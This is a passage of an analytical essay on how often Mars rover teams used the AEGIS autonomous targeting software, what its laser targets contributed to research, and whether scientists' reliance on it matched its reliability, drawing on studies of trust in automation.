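By 11 May 2026, AEGIS had chosen 596 targets on Curiosity and 293 on Perseverance, according to JPL. These are the latest published totals. Some earlier totals count runs instead of targets, and one run can produce several targets or none.

Curiosity's first-year figure of 52, from The Verge Today, apparently leaves out the two uses of pointing refinement that JPL included in its 54.

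| Rover | Counted up to | Total | Average per year | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opportunity | March 2011 | 16 runs | 14 | Estlin and colleagues |
| Curiosity | April 2017 | 52 runs | 57 | The Verge Today |
| Curiosity | March 2018 | over 130 targets | 71 | Francis and Estlin |
| Curiosity | 11 May 2026 | 596 targets | 57 | JPL |
| Perseverance | 25 September 2024 | 170 targets | 73 | Francis and colleagues |
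| Perseverance | 11 May 2026 | 293 targets | 76 | JPL |

The averages are simple divisions. Those for the last counts on Curiosity and Perseverance cover only the time since the previous row, and the others start from the first use of AEGIS on each rover.

Estlin and colleagues count sixteen AEGIS runs on Opportunity "as of March 2010", but that date must be a mistake, because the final checkout took place that month, on sol 2172, and the last run they list came 378 sols later, in about March 2011. Opportunity kept working until 2018, but no later count of its AEGIS runs seems to have been published.

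Opportunity's team used AEGIS in bursts. Eight of the sixteen runs fell within 54 sols, from sol 2278 to sol 2332, and only three came in the next 218 sols. Each run also gained less than on the later rovers. The rover's Mini-TES spectrometer would have suited AEGIS well, but it no longer worked, so the software could only take pictures. Estlin and colleagues expected that the rover could run AEGIS more often if it could check its own resources after a drive, because planners would no longer have to reserve them in advance.

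Curiosity's averages suggest that its use of AEGIS rose before it fell. AEGIS ran 52 times in about eleven months, then chose roughly 78 more targets in the eleven months to March 2018. Some of that rise may come from runs that picked two targets. In July 2016, JPL's *NASA Mars Rover Can Choose Laser Targets on Its Own* (2016) described the rover as frequently choosing several targets a week. The first-year average was just over one run a week, so either that summer was unusually busy or the description overstated the rate.

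### Why a lower count need not mean less trust

The drop from 71 targets a year to 57 could have happened without any change in the team's confidence in AEGIS. Suppose scientists include AEGIS in 90% of the plans where it would be useful and the rover has the resources for it. They would use it 72 times in a year with 80 such plans, and about 57 times in a year with 63. Detecting a change in the team's attitude would require knowing the number of suitable plans, which neither mission seems to have published over several years.

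Curiosity attempted 738 drives in its first seven years, or about 105 a year. If it kept to that pace between May 2016 and March 2018, it made about 190 drives in that period. AEGIS would then have run after roughly two-thirds of them, or somewhat fewer if some runs picked two targets. This fits Francis and Estlin's statement that Curiosity used AEGIS after its drives "more often than not". JPL's claim that the team used it on almost every drive when there was enough power can also be true, but only if power was short after many drives.

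Power has become scarcer since. Curiosity runs on the heat of decaying plutonium, and Herkenhoff explained in *Making the Most of Limited Power* (2023) that its batteries now take longer to recharge than they used to. He added that the engineers had found enough savings to keep the limits less severe than people had expected. A NASA mission update describes how the rover also spends more power on keeping warm during Mars's long, cold southern winters, which leaves less time for science. A drop in AEGIS runs in a given year may therefore reflect only a shortage of power.

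The team didn't always drop AEGIS when power was short. In one plan, made while Curiosity was photographing Vera Rubin Ridge, the scientists who study the atmosphere and environment saved power by taking no pictures, but the plan kept an AEGIS observation after a drive of about 11 metres, according to a NASA post. The post doesn't say whether anyone weighed the pictures against the AEGIS observation, but someone evidently thought the observation was worth the power.

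On other days AEGIS was easy to add. In December 2024, Curiosity's geology planners had a two-sol plan with a drive of about 50 metres on the first sol. They couldn't choose any targets for the second sol, so they had AEGIS choose one, according to a USGS post.

How often a team used an AEGIS function is not a reliable measure of how much they trusted it. Curiosity's team used pointing refinement far less often than target selection in the first year, even though refinement requires less trust. Most targets are big enough for the laser to hit without it. Francis and Estlin explain that the ChemCam team used refinement only when a feature was so small that the laser might miss, because it takes time to capture and search the extra picture.

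### When the Perseverance team leaves AEGIS out

The Perseverance team now includes AEGIS by default in plans with a drive. Francis and colleagues give two reasons for leaving it out. Either energy is very limited, or an occasional activity needs the part of the post-drive period when SuperCam would measure the chosen target. Neither reason involves doubts about the choice of rock, but the engineers who built AEGIS wrote this account, and they may not have heard every doubt or may not have thought a short conference paper was the place to discuss it.

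AEGIS is less needed in plans without a drive, and many of Perseverance's plans have none. The rover's main job is to collect rock samples, so it often stays in one place to scrape, examine and drill. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover had ground 56 patches of rock clean and sealed 31 sample tubes by 21 December 2025.

In January 2025 the Eaton fire closed JPL, and the mission suspended operations for twelve days. By the time work resumed, the fires had forced more than a sixth of the team that operates the rover's wheels, arm and drill out of their homes. The AEGIS average still rose slightly over this nineteen-month period, from 73 targets a year to 76. The increase amounts to about five extra targets, which is too few to interpret.

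### From Bunsen Peak to Bright Angel

The most detailed record of use covers a single drive campaign in the spring of 2024. Between sols 1092 and 1175, Perseverance drove 2.44 kilometres from a place called Bunsen Peak to one called Bright Angel. Francis and colleagues counted how many of the plans used AEGIS, and how many of the targets that SuperCam measured with its laser came from the software:

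| Plans in the campaign | Number |
| --- | --- |
| All uplink plans | 48 |
| Plans that used AEGIS | 45 |
| Plans in which AEGIS chose half or more of the targets | 35 |
| Plans in which AEGIS chose every target | 12 |

SuperCam measured 112 targets in all. People chose 56 of them and AEGIS chose the other 56.

The 45 out of 48 (94%) is the best available figure for reliance on AEGIS, because it counts the team's decisions and includes the total number of plans. Francis and colleagues don't explain the other three plans. They may not have included a drive, in which case the team used AEGIS in every plan that took the rover somewhere new.

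The equal split of targets is harder to interpret. Driving took up most of the time in many of these plans, sometimes at the expense of measurements before the drive, so AEGIS made up for targets that the team had no time to measure. The planners may also have given up their own targets more readily because they expected AEGIS to measure something that afternoon, and the counts fit either explanation. The second explanation would mean a much stronger form of reliance, since the planners would be giving up a rock they could see for one they couldn't.

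We would also expect AEGIS to be used most during a drive campaign, but its use in this one was unusually high even so. The 83 sols made up about a tenth of the time between the operations team's first use of AEGIS and September 2024, but they accounted for a third of the 170 targets. Excluding those sols lowers the average from 73 targets a year to about 54, slightly below Curiosity's long-run 57. The apparent difference between the two rovers could therefore be due to this one spring campaign.

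The terrain probably also raised the count. Perseverance usually steers itself, but Maimone and colleagues report that it couldn't from sol 1096 to sol 1159, because the ground was steeper or rockier than its navigation software allowed at the time. The campaign averaged only about 50 metres of driving per plan. In June 2025, on easier ground, the rover covered 411.7 metres in one sol. Over that distance in the spring of 2024, it would have parked about eight times instead of once, each time giving AEGIS a new place to look for targets.

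Per kilometre driven, Curiosity used AEGIS about as often in its first year with the software as Perseverance did. It ran AEGIS 52 times over about 2.5 kilometres, or once every 48 metres. Curiosity took eleven months to cover that distance and Perseverance took less than three, so AEGIS ran about four times as often per month on Perseverance, even though both teams seem to have used it at most of their stops.

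Over longer periods, AEGIS has supplied a much smaller share of Curiosity's laser targets. ChemCam had fired at more than 1,400 targets by July 2016. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, it had observed 3,630 targets by January 2021 and fired its laser at five-sixths of them, or about 3,000. It therefore fired at roughly 1,600 new targets between those dates. Wagstaff and colleagues report that AEGIS had selected over 250 targets by 2020, so its share was around one in six. Olivier Gasnault, who led ChemCam's science operations, told JPL in 2016 that AEGIS "does not replace an existing mode, but complements it", and this still fairly described its use on Curiosity years later.

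### ChemCam's firing rate before and after

The AEGIS team also measures the software's effect by how often ChemCam fires. JPL, citing Verma and colleagues, reports a 25% increase, from 255 laser shots per sol before AEGIS to 311 afterwards, but those counts give an increase of 22%. The Verge Today reported a 28% rise in the first year, from 256 to 327 shots a day. The two "after" figures probably cover different periods, and the 25% may be rounded from a value between 22% and 28%.

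Two ChemCam milestones let readers check these rates without relying on the AEGIS team. The instrument fired its 500,000th shot on sol 1821, in September 2017, at a small dark pebble that may have been a piece of meteorite (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2017). It fired its millionth on sol 4281, in August 2024 (*ChemCam fires ‘millionth’ laser shot on Mars*, 2024).

The first milestone, half a million shots, supports the claim. If ChemCam averaged 256 shots per sol until AEGIS went into routine use on sol 1343, it had fired about 344,000 by then. It fired the remaining 156,000 over the next 478 sols, an average of 327 per sol, which is the same as the reported rate for the first year.

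The increase didn't last. The next half-million shots, up to the second milestone, took 2,460 sols, an average of 203 per sol, which is a fifth below the rate before the rover had AEGIS. Even counting from sol 1343, which includes the busy first years, the average up to August 2024 was about 223. JPL's figure of 311 "after AEGIS rollout" must therefore cover a shorter period than the whole time since 2016, but its page doesn't give the dates.

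AEGIS may still have helped, because the rover had less power to share among its instruments and the rate might have fallen further without it. The number of shots at targets that AEGIS chose is more useful to know, and the published totals allow a rough estimate of it. By July 2016, ChemCam had fired more than 350,000 shots at more than 1,400 targets, or about 250 at each. At that rate, 52 AEGIS targets in the first year would account for about 13,000 shots, or 40 per sol.

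The reported increase was 71 per sol. AEGIS's own targets would explain slightly more than half of it, or less if they replaced blind shots already counted in the earlier average. The rest most likely came from scientists choosing more targets or measuring them at more points. JPL says that when Curiosity's managers applied for more funding, they cited AEGIS as a key reason for the mission's rising productivity. That seems fair for 2016 and 2017, though AEGIS wasn't the only reason.

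The same estimate for the later years again gives about 40 shots per sol, because AEGIS was choosing around 57 targets a year. By then ChemCam's total had dropped to 203 shots per sol, so AEGIS's share had grown from about an eighth to about a fifth. Shots at all other targets fell from roughly 290 per sol to 160. These numbers assume that AEGIS's targets got as many shots each as other targets, which may be wrong by about a quarter in either direction. Unless the error is much larger, Curiosity's scientists cut back on their own laser targets far more than on those they left to AEGIS.

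## How scientists used AEGIS results in planning and research

Measurements of AEGIS targets sometimes reach Earth before the team plans the next sol, so scientists can follow up while the rover is still near the rock. Francis and Estlin wrote in 2018 that Curiosity's team had often done this when the chemistry was interesting. They gave no count, but JPL names two cases from the rover's first year with AEGIS, and the mission's updates describe what the scientists did next.

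### Salt on sol 1612 and an odd rock on sol 1662

Curiosity's plan for sol 1612, in February 2017, included a drive followed by a late-afternoon AEGIS run. ChemCam was to measure a 3-by-3 grid of points on whatever rock the software picked, according to the space journalist Leonard David. In *Mars Science Laboratory Observations of Chloride Salts in Gale Crater, Mars*, Thomas, Ehlmann and colleagues (2019) found that the fourth point gave the strongest chlorine signal of the more than 19,000 points ChemCam had measured up to sol 2127.

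They estimated that the material at that point was about 15% chlorine by weight, which would mean about 25% halite, or rock salt. Most bedrock points had less than about 3% chlorine, too little for ChemCam to detect reliably. The 15% figure is rough, because calibrations against laboratory samples gave 15% to 42%, while a calculation from the sodium at the same point gave about 14%. Chloride salts are among the last minerals to form as salty water dries up, so they help scientists work out what happened to the crater's lakes and groundwater.

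Finding the salt was luck, because AEGIS didn't recognise it. AEGIS chose the rock from a greyscale picture, and each laser point is only about half a millimetre wide. In most of the high-chlorine bedrock that Thomas and colleagues studied, the salty point looked just like the points around it. AEGIS's contribution was to provide the rock ChemCam needed for a measurement that afternoon.

JPL says that the chlorine result prompted a follow-up campaign. The next plan fits this but doesn't confirm it. In *Sols 1614-1616*, Herkenhoff, who chaired the planning, lists three bedrock targets for ChemCam. Around one of them, the team also scheduled overlapping readings with the APXS, a chemistry instrument on the rover's arm, to look for variations in composition. Those readings would be a sensible response to finding salt in one point out of nine, but they would also be ordinary work beside a good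 block of bedrock. Herkenhoff doesn't mention chlorine or AEGIS. Some of the rover's data arrived late that day, so the planners may not have had the chlorine result when they started.

The link is much clearer for sol 1662. Curiosity drove about 24 metres, AEGIS picked a rock, and ChemCam found unusual amounts of phosphorus, manganese and iron in it. In *Sols 1664-1665*, Herkenhoff calls it "an interesting rock" and reports that the team scheduled ChemCam and the colour camera to observe it before the next drive. The scientists also named it Chebeague Island.

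ChemCam had four targets before that drive: AEGIS's rock, a bright rock, some exposed bedding and a sand ripple. Going back to AEGIS's rock took a slot that a new target could have had, which is better evidence of interest than a colour photograph, because AEGIS's targets often get one anyway. David reports that in August 2025 the team planned a colour photograph of a piece of bedrock that AEGIS had picked on sol 4626.

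JPL describes the response to sol 1662 as a follow-up campaign too. That term seems too strong if the repeat observation was the only follow-up, since the rover drove on that same sol. The scientists already had the chemistry results when they decided that the rock deserved a second look, so they needed to trust ChemCam's reading but not AEGIS's judgement.

### Planning around measurements the rover has already made

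Francis, Estlin and colleagues (2018), in *Incorporating AEGIS autonomous science into mars science laboratory rover mission operations*, write that Curiosity's science operations adapted to AEGIS in both procedures and exploration strategies. One example is the plan for sols 1664 and 1665, which covered two sols because planning was restricted that week. Before the drive, the scientists planned more observations of the rock from the last AEGIS run. For the day after the drive, they scheduled AEGIS to choose two new targets, and they could use those results in the next plan.

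An AEGIS measurement can be useful even if it contains nothing unusual. Francis and Estlin give the example of a rover parked among three distinct rock units. If AEGIS has already measured one of them, the team can concentrate on the other two. They say AEGIS's targets have often helped complete the survey of a site when time was short.

Dividing the work this way relies on AEGIS more heavily than returning to an odd rock does, because scientists who skip a rock unit give up measurements they would otherwise have made. A grid of laser points covers only a few centimetres, so one target can be a poor sample of a whole unit, especially if some of the points landed on sand. The team can check for stray points in the close-up pictures before deciding, but the pictures are less helpful if AEGIS hit clean rock with unusual chemistry.

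The clearest published example of AEGIS saving time comes from Opportunity. On sol 2550, AEGIS found several large boulders that greatly interested the scientists, and the panoramic camera photographed them through several filters. Estlin and colleagues report that the operations team could then spend more of the next sol on driving and other science, instead of cutting these short to take the pictures. They don't say how much time this saved. Opportunity was still on its 19-kilometre journey to Endeavour crater, so extra driving time was valuable.

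Francis and colleagues say that newer features of AEGIS on Perseverance let the team react faster to the targets it picked, and that this led to useful changes in how people chose their own targets. They give no example.

These benefits depend on getting the data to Earth. Popular Science's *The Curiosity rover and other spacecraft are learning to think for themselves* reports that Curiosity's team doesn't use AEGIS when the rover already has too much data waiting to be sent.

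### Driving on without a sample

When Perseverance began using AEGIS, Roger Wiens wrote in NASA's announcement that quick results could alert the team to unusual compositions before the rover moved on. The results can also help the team decide to leave a site. JPL, citing Verma and colleagues, describes a site where the team was looking for rocks with a particular chemistry. SuperCam's measurements of AEGIS's targets showed that the local rocks lacked that chemistry, and the team drove on without using a sampling cycle there.

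A sampling cycle uses up mission time because it keeps the rover in one place, but a team that leaves may never return. Of all the published uses of AEGIS, this is probably the one where a misleading pick could have harmed the mission most.

AEGIS could miss the rocks the team wanted even when they were there. At a hypothetical site where 30% of the rocks had the right chemistry, three picks made independently of chemistry would miss all of them about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34). If the right rocks were dark and AEGIS was set to pick light ones, the chance of missing them would be higher still, and more picks with the same settings wouldn't help much.

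JPL doesn't name the site or the chemistry, or say how many targets the team had measured. By then the scientists would also have had pictures of the site and maps made from orbit, so AEGIS's data may only have confirmed what they already suspected. JPL says that the measurements "informed" such decisions, which could mean that they changed the team's plans or only supported them. The team was willing to use AEGIS's picks as evidence about a whole site, but JPL's account doesn't show how much weight it gave them.

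### The silica rock of sol 910

The best-documented research result from an AEGIS target began in September 2023, when Perseverance had just reached the Margin Unit, a band of rock rich in olivine and carbonate along the inside edge of Jezero crater. On sol 910, AEGIS picked a shiny, light-toned float rock about 5 centimetres across. The rock was partly buried, and its surface was covered in small pits.

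Beck, Beyssac and colleagues (2025), in *From hydrated silica to quartz*, found that the rock was close to pure silica. Its infrared spectrum showed bound water and hydroxyl, and the closest match was chalcedony, a very fine-grained quartz that contains a few per cent water. Some of the oldest known microfossils on Earth come from silica-rich rocks, so a rock like this is very promising to sample.

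It was the first of six silica-rich targets that stood out among more than 9,000 SuperCam analyses. AEGIS chose two of the six and people chose four:

| Target | Chosen by | Probable material | Usable evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AEGIS_910A | AEGIS | Chalcedony | Laser, infrared |
| Elves_Chasm | People | Opal | Laser, infrared |
| Emmons_Glacier | People | Quartz | Laser, infrared, Raman |
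| Margaret_Falls | People | Quartz | Laser, infrared |
| Owyhigh_Lakes | People | Quartz | Laser, infrared |
| A second AEGIS target | AEGIS | Quartz | Laser |

Beck and colleagues propose that all six rocks came from one hydrothermal system, in which hot water carried dissolved silica up through the rock. The quartz would have formed deepest, the chalcedony above it, and the opal at the surface. The rock AEGIS picked is the only chalcedony of the six, so the middle level of the model depends on it.

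The model is less certain than the measurements. All six were loose pieces, so nobody knows where they formed, and Beck and colleagues stress that a single system is only the simplest explanation. JPL lists sol 910 as the first detection of silica-rich material from an ancient hydrothermal system at Jezero, treating the proposed origin as settled.

The second AEGIS target was less useful because it lay in shadow, which made its infrared spectra unusable. The researchers inferred from its chemistry and its resemblance to nearby rocks that it was quartz. The firmest identification of quartz came from Emmons_Glacier, a target that people had chosen and the only one of the six that SuperCam measured with Raman spectroscopy.

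Two out of six doesn't show whether AEGIS is better or worse than people at finding silica, because the numbers are tiny and AEGIS and people had different opportunities to find it. AEGIS's settings favour light-toned targets like the sol 910 rock, so it would probably have been less likely to pick an equally important dark rock.

### Sampling bias in the combined data

SuperCam measures targets chosen by AEGIS in the same way as those chosen by people, with the same instrument settings. Francis and colleagues therefore call the two sets of data directly comparable, and scientists analyse them together. A laser reading is equally good whoever chose the rock, but averages and percentages also depend on how people and AEGIS chose the rocks, so they aren't necessarily comparable.

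Perseverance's default AEGIS profile is set to favor light-toned outcrop, and Curiosity's scientists had asked for the same kind of target on sol 1400. If brightness is related to composition, targets chosen this way will misrepresent the overall composition of the rocks.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of the outcrop in each of two areas is light-toned, and scientists pick light and dark rock equally often, while AEGIS picks light rock 80% of the time. If scientists chose every target in the first area and AEGIS chose half the targets in the second, light rock would make up 50% of the measurements in the first and 65% in the second. Someone comparing the two areas could wrongly conclude that the second has more light-toned rock.

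Human choices are biased too, because scientists look for veins, odd colours and anything else that might settle a scientific debate. The ChemCam team suspected such a bias in its own targets in the first years of the mission. AEGIS may reduce another kind of bias, because it measures rocks at stops where the team would otherwise have measured none. Francis and Estlin say that the closer spacing of measurements has helped studies of how rocks vary along the route. But AEGIS still chooses rocks by their appearance, unlike the blind shots it replaced.

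Whether biased target selection matters depends on the research question. Beck and colleagues wanted to know whether silica-rich rocks exist at Jezero and what they are made of. They state which two targets AEGIS chose, but they don't need to correct for the bias because a biased search can still answer both questions.

Thomas and colleagues also studied how chlorine varied along Curiosity's route, a question more sensitive to bias in target selection. They found more high-chlorine points higher up the mountain, but AEGIS went into routine use partway up, so the method of choosing targets changed too. Their methods section describes separating rock from soil, veins and nodules, which deals with AEGIS's preference for rock. It doesn't mention separating AEGIS's targets from those people chose, so a preference for light rock could remain in the data.

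The effect on their result is probably small. AEGIS had supplied about 130 targets by March 2018. At nine points each, that would be roughly 1,200 points, or 6% of the total. The salty points in bedrock also tended to look like their neighbours, so a preference for brightness wouldn't have led AEGIS to them.

AEGIS probably chose a larger share of the targets that Bedford, Ravanis and colleagues (2026) used in *Lake- and groundwater-associated alteration of the olivine-rich Margin unit in Jezero crater*. They combine data from more than 185 bedrock targets, and the sols they cover include most of the spring 2024 drive on which AEGIS chose half of SuperCam's targets. They sort the measurements by chemistry and find, for example, that 25% resemble olivine and 17% are rich in carbonate. These percentages describe SuperCam's measurements, and the proportions in the ground could be different.

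Bedford and colleagues account for some distortions. They remove the 20% of measurements that seem to have hit dust or coatings instead of rock. Because SuperCam could target only some of the ridges the rover passed, their map also includes ridges that appear in photographs but that SuperCam never measured. Neither step addresses the preference for light rock, and none of these three papers seems to weight its data by how the team or the software chose the targets.

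A simple check would be to repeat an analysis without AEGIS's targets and see whether the answer changes. This is fairly easy because AEGIS's targets usually keep a label such as AEGIS_910A. Follow-ups are harder to handle. Chebeague Island has a human name, but people chose to measure it again because of AEGIS. The combined data can also include both the AEGIS measurements and the follow-up, so that one unusual rock is counted twice.

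### Insurance for narrow veins

Pointing refinement raises far fewer of these questions because people choose the target. If the scientists want a particular vein, AEGIS only has to move the laser onto it, so refinement doesn't bias the choice of rocks toward light outcrop. Francis calls refinement "pointing insurance" in JPL's 2017 press release.

The comparison with insurance is a good one because the team spends a little time each time, a few minutes according to Popular Science, to avoid having to repeat the measurement in the next plan or losing the vein altogether if the rover drives away.

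Measuring a short line of laser points takes about half an hour. If refinement takes three minutes and a miss means repeating the whole measurement, refinement saves time on average when it has more than a 10% chance of preventing a miss. The threshold is lower if the rover is about to leave, because there may be no second attempt.

Popular Science reports that both corrections in the first year turned a miss into a hit. This suggests that the scientists were good at recognising which shots needed help. It doesn't mean that ChemCam usually misses, since the team saved refinement for the shots it was most worried about.

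## Whether scientists' reliance matched the software's reliability

By Lee and See's definition, reliance on AEGIS has to fit its reliability in each kind of situation, so a high overall rate of use doesn't settle the question. A team could rely on the software sensibly over bedrock and too heavily over sand. The published evidence supports a rough judgement for five situations:

| Situation | How well AEGIS does | What the teams do | Does reliance match? |
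| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plenty of light outcrop | Usually picks what the team wanted | Run it after most drives | Yes |
| Little or no outcrop | Picks loose rocks, sometimes soil | Run it anyway, on Perseverance usually with the same settings | Probably |
| Sun in the source image | Found no usable target in the one known case | Aimed later images away from the west | Yes, in that case |
| Long drives over new ground | Well, according to its developers, who give no rate | Let it choose up to all of a plan's laser targets | Unclear |
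| Deciding whether to leave a site | Nobody has measured this | Drove on without a sample at least once | Unclear |

The conclusion about outcrop is best supported for Curiosity, because Perseverance has no published success rate. Where rock is sparse, running AEGIS is reasonable because a blind shot would probably hit soil too. The scientists' expectations could still be wrong without changing how they use the software, since a planner who confidently expects bedrock would send the rover the same commands as one who knows the next pick may well be soil.

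The response to problems with sunlight is the clearest sign that a team adjusted its use of AEGIS to a specific weakness. That failure was easy to notice, though, because AEGIS returned no target at all. If bad light had instead made AEGIS pick a decent rock over a better one, the team might not have changed anything.

Relying on AEGIS on long drives makes sense if the alternative is no measurement. But if people choose no targets at a stop before the rover leaves, scientists can't compare AEGIS's laser data with data from their own choices there. They may therefore learn less about the quality of AEGIS's choices from these drives, where they rely on it most, than from others.

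### A choice that doesn't need much trust

Scientists can fairly easily make good decisions about AEGIS because the alternative is poor. Suppose they value a measurement of outcrop at 10 points, one of soil at 3, and the best other use of the energy at 5. If p is the chance of hitting outcrop, AEGIS is worth running when 10p + 3(1 − p) is more than 5, or when p is above about 29%. A scientist who thinks AEGIS hits outcrop 60% of the time and one who thinks it does so 95% of the time should both run it.

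If the other use is worth 8 points, as it could be when power is short, the threshold rises to 71% and the two scientists should disagree. The points are invented, but the example shows how a team can make the right decision after most drives even if its members have quite inaccurate beliefs about AEGIS.

Research on other automation fits this. *Understanding Is Key*, an analysis of trust in a real-world automation system, describes experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants tended to work by hand when they had more confidence in themselves than in the automation, but they used it, despite its low reliability, when they couldn't manage the plant manually. Scientists who haven't seen the rover's surroundings can't choose a rock themselves.

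### What feedback can and can't do

Rover scientists usually see what AEGIS picked within a few days, and experiments suggest that this kind of feedback matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer reasoning questions and then discuss five of them with a chatbot adviser. Depending on the group, the adviser was right about all, half or none of the first four. They then measured how often the adviser changed a student's answer to the fifth.

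In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the last question, the adviser that had always been right persuaded 95% of its group, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded 61%. In the second experiment, 128 students got no feedback, and the two advisers persuaded 90% and 89% of their groups.

A third experiment, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and made the last question a harder test. The students had answered it correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer:

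| Form of advice | Feedback on earlier answers | Followed the adviser with a good record | Followed the adviser with a bad record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

The one-line hint is closer to AEGIS, which doesn't provide reasons for its choices. The general result is encouraging for the rover teams because people could tell a good source from a bad one when they saw the answers. Geologists should also be able to recognise bedrock in a picture more easily than the students could check an adviser's reasoning.

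But the students in the 67% gave up a correct answer because an adviser that had already given four right answers told them to. A long run of good bedrock picks could similarly make scientists too slow to question a poor one.

Feedback doesn't always change people's trust, either. Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, asked 80 people to judge whether each of 300 images was mostly orange or mostly blue, with advice from an automated aid. They saw the true answer after each image. The aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. They rated their trust every ten images, but their ratings didn't follow the changes in accuracy. People who had started with the accurate aid trusted it more throughout.

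*Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which people's use of the aid did follow its accuracy, even though their trust ratings didn't. So a team could use AEGIS appropriately even if its members trusted it too much or too little. A survey of their opinions alone could therefore mislead as much as a count of runs.

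### Obvious mistakes and adjustable settings

Some research suggests that scientists would give up on AEGIS too soon. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake. *Learning From the Slips of Others*, a study of how the brain responds to errors by automated agents, found that mistakes stand out more on tasks that people find easy, and that the first failure has a lasting effect. A geologist would easily spot the mistake if AEGIS picked a patch of soil from a scene with rocks in it.

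Opportunity's record could fit this pattern, because the team began running AEGIS much less often soon after it picked the rover's own cabling as a target. But loss of confidence is only one possible explanation. Planners also had to set aside time and power for every run, and nobody on the team seems to have attributed the drop in use to that mistake.

On the later rovers, AEGIS stayed in routine use even though it sometimes picked soil by mistake. One likely reason is that these mistakes did little harm. Another may be that scientists can change the settings for the next run.

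Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested whether people are more willing to use a computer model if they can adjust its predictions. The 280 participants predicted hourly bicycle rentals, and all learned that the model's predictions were off by 80 bikes on average, when average demand was 190. Among those who could adjust each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose to use the model, compared with 51.1% of those who had to accept its predictions unchanged or do without them. Showing people how the model worked had no significant effect. An earlier study, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, also found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts.

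If the same holds for rover scientists, control over the scene profile probably did more to persuade them to use AEGIS than its fairly simple selection rule did. But people can become more willing to use software without judging its reliability any better, and correcting it can make them trust it less. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), people who corrected an image-detection system trusted it less than people who didn't, whether or not its accuracy changed. Neither experiment closely matches AEGIS, because scientists set its criteria in advance and can't adjust a pick before the rover acts on it, at least in the usual run straight after a drive.

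### Signs of under-use

Perseverance's operations team may have under-used AEGIS most in the 15 months between the rover's landing and the team's first AEGIS run. At the later average of 73 targets a year, the team missed up to about 90 targets in that time. The actual number was probably smaller, because a new rover's team has other things to learn first.

Distrust is a weak explanation for the delay, since the mission was short of working tools and staff time. The mission also later gave the onboard planner control over parts of the rover's schedule, which doesn't suggest a general dislike of autonomy. Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026) reports that this raised science productivity by more than 10%. Two AEGIS developers, Francis and Gaines, co-wrote an article about the planner, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter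 on Mars* (2026), with their JPL colleague Steve Chien. Specialists who understand both the rover and its autonomous software are presumably scarce, so work on one such system may well delay another.

The planner is weak evidence about trust in AEGIS, however. It schedules activities to save time and energy, whereas AEGIS decides which rock to measure. A scientist could accept software that manages the timetable and still object to software that makes scientific choices.

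AEGIS's job has grown little, which may be another sign of under-use. Researchers have proposed versions that would look for layers or unfamiliar rocks, but neither mission seems to have used one routinely. Limited memory, the expense of testing flight software and the mixed results of the novelty experiments could each explain this even if scientists trusted the software. The documented reasons for leaving AEGIS out of individual plans, such as low power, are also practical. These choices would count as under-use only if AEGIS's measurements were worth more than whatever replaced them, and nobody has published that comparison.

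### Routes to over-use

Over-use would be harder to notice than under-use, because the rover would still send back a good measurement of a rock.

Scientists could overrate AEGIS by judging it only on the rocks it measured, though there is no record that they have. In Shelton's *AI at Work*, a local newspaper article about JPL, Francis says that AEGIS has measured "almost 800 rocks" that the rovers could never have measured otherwise. That total counts a rock even if a better one was in view. Scientists also get pictures of the rocks AEGIS passed over, so they can check its choices, but no published account shows how often they check.

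The software gives them little help with this. Lukas Mandrake, who manages Earth data science at JPL, told Shelton that the lab's systems need to report how confident they are so that people know when not to trust them. AEGIS rejects targets whose distance it can't estimate well, but its published descriptions include no similar warning that a chosen outline may be soil.

Perseverance's long use of one default profile is documented, but harm from it has not been established. The risk is that the scientists' interests change and the profile doesn't. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten people who worked on operations for Curiosity or for both Curiosity and Perseverance. They found that scientists work out what they want gradually, by talking to each other as new data arrives and the options become clearer. If those discussions turn their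 interest to a dark layer, a profile that favors light outcrop will be out of date until someone remembers to change it.

Some journalists misread the 93% success rate. Popular Science wrote that AEGIS chose the same target as a human would have 93% of the time, and Government Executive described the figure as accuracy in selecting "inspection-worthy" targets. The rate measures how often AEGIS picked the requested material, whether or not the rock was interesting. There is no published evidence that the mission's scientists made this mistake.

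A stated success rate can persuade people even when it shouldn't. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with a machine's help. Telling them the machine's accuracy increased their trust in it, even when the stated accuracy was only 50%. But *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of automated mine detection, cites earlier research in which operators who knew a system's reliability relied on it more appropriately. A success rate for AEGIS would probably help most if it covered the terrain ahead, since Curiosity's first-year average could easily make a Perseverance scientist too confident at a sandy stop.

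The most serious possibility is that scientists choose fewer targets because they expect AEGIS to supply some. Francis and Estlin describe a less risky form of this, in which Curiosity's team skips a rock unit that AEGIS has already measured. The scientists can check those measurements before deciding. Dropping a target before AEGIS has picked anything would be much riskier, and nobody has reported a team doing that deliberately.

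The even split of laser targets on Perseverance's long drive in 2024 is hard to interpret because the team was also under pressure to keep moving. In JPL's *Autonomous Systems Help NASA's Perseverance Do More Science on Mars* (2023), Tyler Del Sesto, who helps plan the rover's drives, explained why the team went straight through a boulder field that would have taken weeks to go around: "More time driving means less time for science." Researchers could separate the effect of AEGIS from the effect of this pressure by comparing how many targets people chose in similar plans with and without the software. The 2024 drive doesn't allow this comparison because nearly all of its plans used AEGIS.

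### How far to trust the sources

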